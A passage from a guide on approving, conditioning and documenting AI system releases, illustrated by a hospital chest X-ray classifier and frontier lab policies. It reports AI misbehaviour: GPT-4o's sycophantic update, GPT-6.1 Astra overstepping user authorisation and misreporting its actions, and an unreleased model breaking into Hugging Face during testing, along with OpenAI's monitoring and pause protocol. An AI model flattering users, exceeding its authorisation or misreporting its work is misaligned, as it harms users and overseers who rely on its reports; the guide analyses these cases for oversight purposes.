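To counter the bias, Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers set out to show that the system is unsafe. This approach has its own bias, because a reviewer looking for faults can list many without saying which ones should change the decision. Some of Barrett and colleagues' objections to DeepMind's case concern its format, such as missing definitions and missing links between evidence and claims. The CrowdStrike example matters more because it removes a premise that the conclusion needs.

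Without a safety case, a lab would still have an incentive to make its system look safe, since it can also choose flattering tests for a model card. A safety case at least requires the lab to write down the premises its argument depends on. The reviewers found the CrowdStrike problem without access to Gemini because DeepMind had stated its premise openly. They worry that published criticism will discourage other developers from being as open, and a company that publishes only a summary does give critics much less to criticize.

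The hospital lab can reduce the bias by asking its outside radiologist, before she sees the lab's argument, to write a page on how the new queue could leave a collapsed lung unread. If her page mentions the night shift and the lab's argument doesn't, the lab has found a gap before any patient is affected. Her page should go into the release file unedited, with the lab's answer to each point, including the points it rejects.

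## Deciding whether to release, and on what conditions

The hospital's chief medical officer now has a scope statement, a development record, two test reports and a safety case that does not hold at night. The emergency department keeps asking when the classifier will be ready. He can approve the release, approve it with conditions or refuse it. Somebody may later need to know what he knew and why he made his decision.

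### What makes a sign-off sound

The approver should be one named person, or a body that records its votes. When a meeting approves a system because nobody objected, nobody has accepted the risk. The approver must also be able to refuse in practice, so they shouldn't have promised anyone a release date. Their ability to refuse also depends largely on what happens if they do nothing. If the classifier goes live on 14 December unless they stop it, they have to oppose the emergency department to get another test, whereas if it stays off until they sign, the project team has to bring them the evidence.

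The reviewers should not report to the person who runs the project or otherwise depend on its success. If the hospital's statistician is a co-author of the forthcoming paper, for example, the file should record that. Each reviewer writes and signs an opinion before the meeting, and the approver answers any dissent in writing. Without the signed opinions, the approver may learn of a dissent only from the project's summary, where "a missed case could wait until morning" can become "some questions about night-time workflow".

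Reviewers who refuse release should state what evidence would change their decision. Approval with conditions is the easiest outcome to misuse, because everyone can agree to a condition as vague as "monitor performance closely". Each condition needs an owner, a test and an end date, as in "Until 31 May, the head of radiology checks the reading log every morning and switches the flags off if any image waited over an hour". If the end date passes without a new decision, permission to use the system should end along with the condition, so that the lab doesn't benefit from forgetting the deadline.

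### Effective challenge

Banks have dealt with this problem for longer than AI labs, because a faulty model of credit risk can lose a lot of money before anyone notices. In 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on model risk. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective, informed people who can get the model changed.

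Under the 2011 guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Critics need a reason to look for faults, so they should be separate from the developers, and their pay should not depend on the model's success. They also need the technical knowledge to find faults and enough standing for managers to act on them. Regulators have since replaced the guidance, so a bank should work from the current text, but these requirements are a useful check on any lab's review.

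Influence is easier to overlook than independence or expertise, since a list of reviewers and their qualifications doesn't show it. The hospital's outside radiologist is independent and knows far more about X-rays than the engineer, but she has no standing there. The lab can give her influence by requiring the approver to answer each of her points before signing.

### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

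Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A model with a High level of dangerous ability needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development as well.

These rules date from April 2025. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework. The announcement described new safeguards for training but did not change who decides.

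There is some doubt about who now prepares the evidence for those decisions. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is the safety officer, decide whether to release a model. Under version 3.4 of the company's policy, they receive colleagues' criticism along with the risk report, and the criticism then goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the case for release relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

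Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allows general release of a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels only after an "appropriate" governance body has found the safety case adequate. The February 2025 version gives three internal councils as examples of such bodies. Google DeepMind (2025) updated the framework that September.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
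|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Preparedness Framework, April 2025; revision announced August 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025; updated September 2025 |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | In-house experts, with written criticism from colleagues | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| Who decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and the Trust | A governance body, such as the AGI Safety Council |
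| Who oversees | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The board and the Trust | The AGI Safety Council reviews how the company applies the framework |

None of the three companies gives its reviewers a veto. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who decide are also responsible for the company's revenue. Anthropic's requirement for a second signature, from its safety officer, helps only if that officer is willing to refuse when the chief executive wants to release. At Google DeepMind, the same council may both approve releases and check how well the approval process works.

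Competitors can also affect the standard. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so the least careful company could lower the standard for the others. The clause drew criticism when Fortune (2025) covered it.

### Fixed thresholds or a written argument

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy linked each capability threshold to required safeguards, and the company committed not to train or deploy a model without them. Version 3.0, of February 2026, kept the thresholds but separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a strong argument at each threshold that the risk is low, but it does not promise to stop if it can't make that argument itself.

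One reason for the change is that fixed tests become outdated. Anthropic had already dropped tests specified in advance in October 2024, because they could miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. By February 2026, the thresholds had also become hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

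Anthropic's other reason is competition. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to plan for.

Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine in February that he worried about danger rising gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Each new model may be only slightly riskier than the last, so there is always an argument for releasing one more. A written argument can also have the same bias towards release as a safety case. Anthropic concedes in its policy that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

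The history of the research threshold gives some support to both sides. Anthropic clarified the definition in April and revised it in July. Under the July wording, the threshold is not crossed if AI progress stays steady overall, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI tools. These changes show that the line is hard to draw and that the company can redraw it as its models approach it.

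Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will match them before continuing. It makes no such promise for a close race against a careless competitor, which is probably when a delay would hurt the company most. Anthropic says it may pause in that case too, but that is a weaker assurance than a promise.

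A threshold can be useful even when nobody is sure whether a model has crossed it. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for hacking. Because of this doubt, OpenAI tightened its monitoring at once and held back some of the work. By 1 September it had more evidence and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains. Anthropic could likewise have kept firmer commitments by deciding in advance how to respond to an inconclusive result.

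### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The rollout finished on 25 April, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI published an account of the decision on 2 May. The update had looked good in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

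The testers were competent but had too little influence. The trial also measured whether people liked the answers, a flaw that more users would not have fixed. People tend to like flattery, so OpenAI should have expected a sycophantic model to do well. The update had even used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal.

When testers have a hunch that something is wrong with a model but the measurements look good, the approver can ask them to turn the hunch into a test. OpenAI's testers could have written 50 prompts in which flattery would do harm, such as a user announcing a plan to stop taking medication, and compared the old and new versions' answers without knowing which was which. That might have taken a day or two. OpenAI has since promised to block launches based on such impressions, even when the user trials look good.

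### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but cancelled the release in late September. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and how it reported what it had done. These faults are worse together, because a user relies on the report to find out that the model has overstepped.

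This time the testers had numbers to support their concerns, and the predecessor was a natural minimum standard, since an update should not be less safe than the model it replaces. OpenAI also gave up relatively little by refusing. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra had come out the same month, so customers already had a recent model. The decision shows that OpenAI can refuse an update, but it is weaker evidence that the company would refuse a model it needed to catch up with a competitor.

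Outsiders also can't tell how close the decision was. In a statement quoted by IANS, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but she didn't say what the bar was or how the model scored. A decision record should include both the bar and the score.

### Approving use inside the lab

A lab that cancels a public release still has to decide whether staff may use the model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Jain as saying that development should be safe inside the company as well as at release. A model that oversteps its instructions may do more damage inside the company because of the access it has there.

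Earlier in the year, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, and the company's monitoring was not running on that model. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). If a lab applies a safeguard only to models it believes are dangerous, the safeguard won't cover a dangerous model that the lab has misjudged as safe.

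OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at or above the level of its Sol model uses tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at each token (a small unit of text) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

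That condition is close to well written. It has owners, a test and a time limit, and it calls for a pause when there is uncertainty. It's also expensive, because the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents even earlier, before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, so this is still a proposal.

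Anthropic's policy relies more on reporting. If the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of making that determination. In its next risk report, it must also review how it decided to deploy such models internally. Both requirements apply after staff have started using the model.

Anthropic added a waiting period in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which means work on making AI more capable. The wait, which is an experiment, covers the use in which a flawed model could affect its successors, but waiting doesn't find faults by itself. Its value will depend on which tests staff run in those two weeks and whether someone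 can extend the wait if the results are unclear.

The hospital can similarly run the classifier on live images for two weeks with its flags hidden, and the statistician can compare the results with what the tests predicted.

### When an approval lapses

An approval covers the system that the lab tested, in the setting where the evidence applies. Four kinds of change can end it:

- **Retraining.** New weights can bring new errors, even if the average score improves. The GPT-4o update did not even change the model's name.
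- **New tools.** A language model that could only write text becomes a different system when it can also send email. The same applies if the hospital's queue software starts to page doctors.
- **New users.** Junior doctors may trust a flag more than radiologists do, and another hospital has other machines and patients.
- **Drift.** The system stays the same but its surroundings change, for example when a department replaces an X-ray machine or a flu season brings in more patients.

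The frontier companies have similar triggers. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its report on a model if further training changes the model's abilities or new integrations increase the risk. Anthropic must publish a new analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. Words such as "significantly" leave the company to decide whether the trigger applies, so a lab should define its triggers with numbers wherever it can.

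A release script can catch retraining or the addition of a tool because someone has to decide to make those changes, but drift happens without a decision, so the lab needs a measurement to detect it. If the hospital takes 1,400 images a week, 2% of them show a collapsed lung, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%, about 95 images a week should reach the threshold. Chance alone would move that number by more than 28 in either direction only about once in seven years. The lab can suspend the flags whenever a week's count falls below 67 or rises above 123. Real weeks vary more than this calculation assumes, so there will be some false alarms.

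A failure like the one at Stanford, where almost no image cleared the old cut-off, would show up in the count of flagged images on the first day. The count would not reveal a classifier that flags the usual number of images but picks the wrong ones.

Going back to the last approved version should not need a new approval, as long as its conditions still hold. The lab has to keep that version ready to install.

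### Changes approved in advance

If every retraining needs a full new approval, a lab may keep an outdated model in use to avoid the work. The FDA addresses this for medical devices with predetermined change control plans. The manufacturer describes planned changes in its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

Such a plan has three parts. The first lists the specific changes. The second is the protocol for making them, including the data, the retraining method, the tests with their acceptance criteria, and how users will receive the update. The third is an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks and of how the protocol controls those risks. The device has to stay within its intended use, and a change that departs from the plan may need a new application.

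The hospital could use the same format for its own approvals, whether or not the FDA is involved. The plan might allow one retraining a year, on new images from the same five machines, with the same acceptance criteria. It would not cover adding children. The plan should require at least 390 new cases of collapsed lung without a drain for each test. It should also limit the number of attempts, because with unlimited retries a bad model will eventually pass.

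### The decision on the X-ray queue

The chief medical officer approves the existing release for daytime use only. He could have waited for the new queue software, which moves any image to the front after 40 minutes, but the tester has not yet repeated the queue tests on it.

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approved with conditions by the chief medical officer, 30 November 2026. |
| System | Pneumothorax queue, release 1.3, as the scope statement describes it, with flags active only from 07:00 to 22:00. At 22:00 the queue returns to order of arrival. |
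| Evidence | First test failed: 141 of 150 flagged, with a lower limit of 89.0% against the required 90%. Second test passed: 235 of 250, lower limit 90.3%. Bedside images: 46 of 50. All 300 test images reached the queue. |
| Reason | The classifier should shorten the wait for most collapsed lungs. A missed case still reaches a radiologist within an hour. |
| Dissent | The statistician would refuse. The classifier passed its second test with no case to spare, and she wants a test with 390 cases before any use. |
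| Answer | Both tests gave 94%, and a miss causes a delay of at most an hour if the conditions hold. The statistician will run the larger test on images collected before the approval expires. |
| Not approved | Flags at night, the new queue software, and use at any other hospital. |
| Switching off | Any radiologist on duty may switch the flags off without asking. Only the chief medical officer may switch them back on. |
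| Expiry | 31 May 2027, or earlier if the weights, software, machines or users change. |

| Condition | Owner | Test | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier runs with its flags hidden | Statistician | Between 67 and 123 images reach the threshold in each of two weeks | 13 December 2026, before the first flag |
| The hospital may lawfully use the software | Head of compliance | A signed legal opinion is in the file | 13 December 2026, before the first flag |
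| A radiologist reads every image within an hour while flags are active | Head of radiology | Reading log, every morning; one longer wait switches the flags off | 31 May 2027 |
| The software loses no images | Senior radiographer on shift | Count of images taken and queued, every half hour; one loss switches the flags off | After 15,000 images without a loss, then a daily count until 31 May 2027 |
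| Other urgent patients do not wait longer | Senior emergency nurse | The median wait for their scans is at most five minutes above last winter's, checked weekly | 28 February 2027, when the approver decides whether to continue |

The figure of 15,000 images comes from the rule of three. If the software handles that many without a loss, the true loss rate is unlikely to be above one in 5,000, which at 200 images a day is about one lost image every 25 days. At that pace, reaching 15,000 images takes until the end of February.

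Another approver could reasonably have sided with the statistician. Her objection depends on how much harm an hour's delay does to a patient with a collapsed lung, and the tests didn't measure that. If the department later finds that such delays are more dangerous than the chief medical officer assumed, the record will show which part of his reasoning was wrong.

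## Writing validation disclaimers

In a validation disclaimer, a lab tells users what it has not shown a system can do, and therefore what they must not use it for. A radiologist on shift is unlikely to open the release file, which contains the chief medical officer's conditions, so she needs this shorter text where she works.

Until the classifier was approved, its screen carried the line "For research use only, not validated for clinical use". Liang and colleagues found that generic lines like this are common in the cards of popular models. A radiologist can't tell from such a line whether reading images in the classifier's order counts as clinical use, or whether the classifier failed a test or was never tested. Once the flags go live, the line is also false, because the hospital will use the classifier on patients every day. Seeing the hospital disregard its own warning gives staff a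 reason to ignore later warnings.

### What to write instead

A usable disclaimer has five parts. For release 1.3 they could look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| What the lab tested | Release 1.3, on frontal X-rays of adults in this hospital's emergency department. It flagged 235 of 250 collapsed lungs without a chest drain, including 46 of 50 on bedside images. In an earlier test it flagged 141 of 150. The lab expects about seven in ten flags to be false alarms. |
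| What the lab has not tested | Children. Other hospitals or X-ray machines. How long unflagged images wait at night. Whether patients recover better with the new queue. |
| What you must therefore not do | Do not rule out a collapsed lung because an image has no flag. Do not treat or discharge a patient on the strength of a flag or its absence. Do not leave any image unread. Do not use flags between 22:00 and 07:00. |
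| What would lift a restriction | At night: a pass in the queue tests for the new software, and a new approval. At another hospital: a test there on at least 390 collapsed lungs without a drain, legal clearance and that hospital's own approval. For children: the lab plans no tests. |
| Expiry | Permission to use the flags ends on 31 May 2027, or earlier if the weights, software, machines or users change. The restrictions stay in force. |

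Each prohibition follows from a test result or a gap in the testing. The classifier missed 15 of 250 collapsed lungs, about one in 17, so the absence of a flag doesn't rule out a collapsed lung. A radiologist who knows the reason for a prohibition can also handle situations the lab didn't foresee, such as a colleague phoning to ask whether the queue "found anything".

If the emergency department wants flags at night, it can see from the fourth part which tests to ask for, instead of quietly ignoring a rule. It also helps to say that the lab plans no tests on children, so that nobody waits for those tests.

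The expiry date should be worded so that it ends the permission but leaves the restrictions in place. Otherwise, a reader could think the restrictions had expired too.

The full text is too long for the queue screen, so the lab could put two sentences and a link there: "Flags change the reading order only. An unflagged image can still show a collapsed lung." Researchers who receive a copy of the classifier need a different text, mainly saying that nobody who treats the patients may see the scores. That wording is clearer than "research use", because research and treatment often happen in the same building and with the same images.

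### CLIP and Whisper

OpenAI attached warnings to two public models that other people then built on. The first, CLIP, dates from January 2021. It measures how well an image matches a piece of text, so anyone can turn it into a classifier by writing a list of labels. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP put "any deployed use case" out of scope, whether commercial or not. The company explained that CLIP's performance varied with the list of labels, so each task needed its own tests. Even for image search in a constrained setting, it advised against using CLIP without thorough testing on a fixed list of labels. It ruled out some surveillance and face recognition uses regardless of how well the model performed.

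This is better than most disclaimers, since it gives a reason and the kind of evidence a user would need. But OpenAI didn't specify what result would be good enough, or a date for reviewing the restriction. Almost six years later, the card still describes deployment as "currently" out of scope.

The Hugging Face page for one version of CLIP shows 6,420,782 downloads in a month. Many may be for research or come from automated scripts, so the number doesn't show how many products use the model, but some do. The image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, originally used the text half of this version to process prompts. OpenAI had also published CLIP's code under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use even though the card advised against it.

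Some developers may have done the careful testing that OpenAI wanted, so widespread use doesn't prove that developers ignored the warning. But the restriction covered every deployment and gave no criteria for lifting it, so even carefully tested deployments were out of scope.

The second model, Whisper, turns speech into text and sometimes adds passages that nobody spoke. OpenAI warned against using it in "high-risk domains" and in decision-making where errors could have serious consequences. Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in the Associated Press article *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits.

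One group of researchers found 187 fabrications in more than 13,000 clear audio snippets, or roughly one in 70. In a separate analysis, nearly 40% of the fabrications were harmful or concerning. One was a nonexistent medication, "hyperactivated antibiotics". These rates don't apply directly to Nabla's tool, because Nabla retrained the model on medical language and a consultation is much longer than a snippet.

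Nabla knew about the problem, said it was working on it, and required clinicians to edit and approve each note. It is debatable whether this use breached OpenAI's warning, since drafting a note that a doctor then corrects may not count as decision-making. The clinicians were also further removed from the warning because they used a product with another company's name on it.

A more specific disclaimer would have been harder to argue with. OpenAI could have written that Whisper sometimes invents text, especially around pauses and background noise, and that nobody should use it for records they can't check against the original audio. Nabla's tool would clearly have violated that condition, because it erased the audio for what the company called "data safety reasons".

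OpenAI has offered newer transcription models since March 2025, but developers can keep using Whisper because its weights are public.

Google was more specific in the card it published in 2025 with MedGemma, its open model for medical text and images. It told developers to validate and adapt MedGemma for their own use, and said the outputs were not meant to "directly inform" diagnosis, treatment or patient management. Unlike "high-risk domains", this wording names the decisions at stake. The word "directly" still leaves room for dispute, for example over a tool that only changes the order in which a radiologist reads scans. The card also set no pass mark for the developer's validation and no expiry date.

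### Whether users heed a disclaimer

Experiments give little reason to expect a general warning to change what people do. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, some participants were told to stay sceptical and check every piece of advice from an AI that made mistakes, while others received only information about the AI. The instruction helped in one of four experiments, but overall it made no difference, with a slight tendency to make performance worse. Participants received it only at the start, so its effect may have faded.

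*But it sounded confident*, an experiment with chatbot answers about medical symptoms, found a similar result. Disclaimers had mixed effects on people's willingness to seek a second opinion, depending on the scenario. The accuracy of the advice mattered most, and participants trusted inaccurate advice significantly less. This finding is reassuring only where people can recognise an error.

A disclaimer can make a system seem more trustworthy. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) surveyed 52 people, one of whom felt more confident in an AI because the disclaimer made it seem aware of its limits. The survey found no significant difference between small print, bold text and a banner at the top, but it is weak evidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 for bold text, so the ratings are probably a poor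 measure of real influence.

These experiments used general warnings, so they don't show whether a disclaimer with test results and specific prohibitions would work better. With a specific disclaimer, readers who want to comply can at least tell how to, but the hospital will have to measure whether its radiologists comply.

Some chatbots have largely stopped giving disclaimers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the one 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. The 2022 model gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on drug safety and interactions.

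Sharma and colleagues counted statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" as disclaimers, but not recommendations to see a doctor. Such a recommendation may help a patient more than a reminder that the chatbot is an AI, so the decline in disclaimers doesn't show that the answers became less careful overall.

For medical images, the study reports that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit the study's own results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a disclaimer for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Even with rates at or near zero for the other three models from 2025, a simple average across the four is about 10%. The decline for text questions doesn't have this problem, but none of these figures cover the chatbots of late 2026.

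Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the case. Adapting the disclaimer makes sense, but including one in every answer is harder to justify because people may stop noticing a warning they see all the time.

### Why a label does not settle legal status

A lab might still want a disclaimer for legal protection, even if few users heed it. In the US, the label "research use only" offers less protection than many labs assume.

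The FDA's *Distribution of In Vitro Diagnostic Products Labeled for Research Use Only* (2013) covers tests on samples from the body, such as blood or saliva. A manufacturer can ship such a test without the usual review while it is in laboratory research, provided the label warns against diagnostic use. But the label alone doesn't exempt the test, because the FDA looks at all the circumstances, including the manufacturer's advertising, instructions and customers, to decide what use the manufacturer intends.

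If a manufacturer helps a clinical laboratory validate its test for patients, the FDA treats that help as evidence that the manufacturer intends the test for clinical use. A customer's signed promise to use the test only for research doesn't by itself relieve the manufacturer of responsibility. The FDA treats misuse by a customer differently. RAPS (2013), a society for regulatory professionals, noted that the final guidance relied on the manufacturer's intent and had apparently dropped the references to actual use.

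The FDA applied this approach in its warning letter *Agena Bioscience, Inc* (2024). Agena sold a panel that detects gene variants in colon tumours. The panel's labelling and Agena's website carried the words "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." The FDA cited evidence against this disclaimer, including shipments to clinical laboratories, a guide to interpreting the results and a website that advertised "clinically relevant variants". One of Agena's directors had also told the inspector that customers used its products to diagnose patients.

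The FDA used even a safety notice as evidence against Agena. In 2021 the company had warned customers that some batches could miss certain variants, and one recipient was a hospital in Texas. Withholding the warning would not have helped Agena, because the FDA also cited it for failing to report the same fault to the agency.

According to National Law Review's *What to Watch* (2025), this was the first such letter to a maker of research-only products in more than five years. A second followed a year later, in *DRG Instruments GmbH* (2025). DRG, a German company, sold a saliva test for the hormone cortisol in diagnostic and research versions. The FDA had told the company in 2017 that changes to the diagnostic version needed a new clearance, which DRG never obtained. The research version had the same new antibody and measuring range.

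DRG showed the inspector letters in which customers acknowledged that the test was for research only. The FDA looked at the customers' websites and concluded that the customers probably ran diagnostic tests. It then took steps to stop both versions at the US border. Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which Physitemp said its temperature probes were mainly for laboratory research and not for human use. The FDA acknowledged this but maintained its criticism.

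The 2013 guidance doesn't cover X-ray software, but the FDA judges the intent behind other devices similarly. WHOOP, a maker of fitness wristbands, trained a model to estimate blood pressure from signals recorded during sleep. The FDA Group's *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown* quotes the company's bold disclaimer that the feature "is not a medical device". In its letter *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), the FDA replied that the disclaimers could not outweigh what the feature was designed to do. It cited people who were using the feature to monitor their high blood pressure as evidence that the disclaimers didn't work.

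WHOOP kept the feature running, and the dispute ended in its favour. SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* reports that the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products in January 2026 and later closed the case. The FDA's closing letter cites changes to the product and its labelling, and applies only to the modified version. Wording can therefore help when it matches the product and the agency's policy.

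Suppose another hospital asks the X-ray lab for its classifier. If the lab sends it "for research use only" and then helps that hospital's emergency department choose a threshold, the FDA could see the help as evidence that the lab intended clinical use. The lawyers Vaughan and Watkins (2024), in *FDA Warning Letter Marks Significant Shift in Enforcement of Laboratory Developed Tests*, think AI diagnostic tools are very unlikely to qualify for the research route if their makers sell them to others. They also discuss a separate FDA rule on tests that laboratories develop for themselves. A court has since struck down that rule, but the 2013 guidance remains.

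This conflicts with the advice to include test results. In *FDA Warning Letter Is a Stark Reminder*, the law firm Mintz tells makers of research-only tests not to make claims about accuracy in clinical practice, and "235 of 250" could look like such a claim. The lab can reduce the risk by writing two notices. The notice for its own radiologists includes the results, because the hospital openly uses the classifier on patients. The notice for outside researchers can refer to the published study and leave out any advice on reading scans. A lawyer should check both.

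### Giving a disclaimer force

A lab that doesn't want to rely on readers' goodwill can back its disclaimer with a licence, limits on who gets the system, or checks in the software.

A lab can enforce a restriction in court if the model's licence includes it. The licence for the first public version of Stable Diffusion, for example, forbids using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results. Anyone who passes the model on must pass on the restrictions too. The MIT licences for CLIP and Whisper had no such terms. Even with such terms, a lab can act only after it discovers a breach, and a university lab may be unable to afford a lawsuit.

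The lab can stop some misuse before it starts by controlling who may use the system. If it hosts the system itself, it can also close an account. DRG's letters show why a signature is a weak check. Before giving a researcher the classifier, the X-ray lab should find out what the researcher's department does and who will see the scores.

Software can apply a restriction when someone uses the model. *PAC Studio Machine Learning* (Dang, Heiniger-Schell and Lupascu, 2026) describes a program for materials scientists who use radioactive atoms to study the inside of solids. Each trained model comes with a model card that records the conditions it was trained for, such as the range of frequencies and the time intervals between measurements. When a scientist analyses new data, the program can compare the current settings with the card and warn about any that fall outside those conditions. For some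 older models that lack a complete card, the program reconstructs what it can and marks the result as unverified.

The program can check only what the card lists, so unusual data may pass if every listed setting is in range. The models also learned from simulated measurements, and Dang and colleagues leave broad testing on real measurements to later work. An answer can therefore be wrong even if the program gives no warning.

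A lab also has to choose between a warning and a refusal. A warning suits a scientist who is exploring and can check the answer by other means. A refusal suits the X-ray queue, because an image that the software declines to score simply keeps its usual place. The lab can go through its restrictions one by one and ask what backs each of them:

| Restriction | What backs it | What can still go wrong |
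|---|---|---|
| No children | The software reads the patient's age and leaves the image unscored. | The image file has the wrong date of birth. |
| No flags at night | The queue returns to order of arrival at 22:00. | The software's clock is an hour out after the change to summer time. |
| No use after 31 May 2027 | The flags switch off unless the chief medical officer has entered a new approval. | Somebody changes the date to avoid disruption. |
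| No use at another hospital | A licence, and copies only for named researchers. | A researcher passes on a copy. |
| No ruling out a collapsed lung because a flag is missing | The wording on the screen, and training. | A tired radiologist looks less closely at an unflagged image. |

The software can enforce the first three restrictions almost completely. It can't enforce the last one, because that depends on how carefully a radiologist looks at an image after seeing that it has no flag.

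## Writing human-review conditions

A human-review condition requires a person to examine a system's outputs before they take effect. A lab can't program a radiologist to look carefully at an unflagged image, so it usually writes the rule "A human must review all outputs." Nobody could comply with that rule in the X-ray queue, because the classifier's output is an image's place in the queue, which takes effect before any radiologist opens the image.

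The rule also allows reviews that protect nobody, such as a student glancing at the flagged images. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes software that ranks job applicants and gives recruiters a shortlist. The recruiters make the final decision, but if they read only the shortlist, they miss any good applicant whom the software ranked too low.

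### The parts of a usable clause

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, take four requirements for an effective reviewer from earlier research. The reviewer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which an exhausted person may lack) and the motivation to do the job properly. A clause can't supply motivation, but it can deal with most of the rest. For the X-ray queue it could look like this:

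| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | The radiologist on the emergency rota, after training on the queue's known failures. A trainee's reading counts only once a radiologist has confirmed it. |
| Outputs | Every image in the queue, whether flagged, unflagged or unscored. |
| Deadline | Within an hour, and before anyone discharges the patient or starts treatment on the strength of the image. |
| Information | The full-size image, the patient's earlier X-rays and the doctor's reason for requesting this one. |
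| Time | At most 20 images an hour for each radiologist. Above that, the head of radiology calls in another. |
| Independent check | The radiologist follows the edge of both lungs on every image and enters "collapsed lung: yes, no or uncertain". Neither a flag nor its absence is a reason for an answer. A second radiologist reads the uncertain images. |
| Override | The radiologist's entry stands, whatever the classifier did. Disagreeing with it takes no extra form or explanation. |
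| No reviewer | If no radiologist can read an image within the hour, the senior radiographer switches the flags off and phones the on-call radiologist. The patient stays until a radiologist has read the image. |

The clause explicitly covers unflagged images because all the classifier's misses are among them. The deadline refers to discharge and treatment because a later reading can't easily undo either. For an AI agent that writes software, the equivalent step might be when its code enters the live product. The code should wait if no engineer is free to review it.

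The limit of 20 images an hour allows three minutes for each. If three quarters of the department's 200 daily images arrive in the 15 hours when the flags are active, they average about ten an hour, so the limit matters only at busy times.

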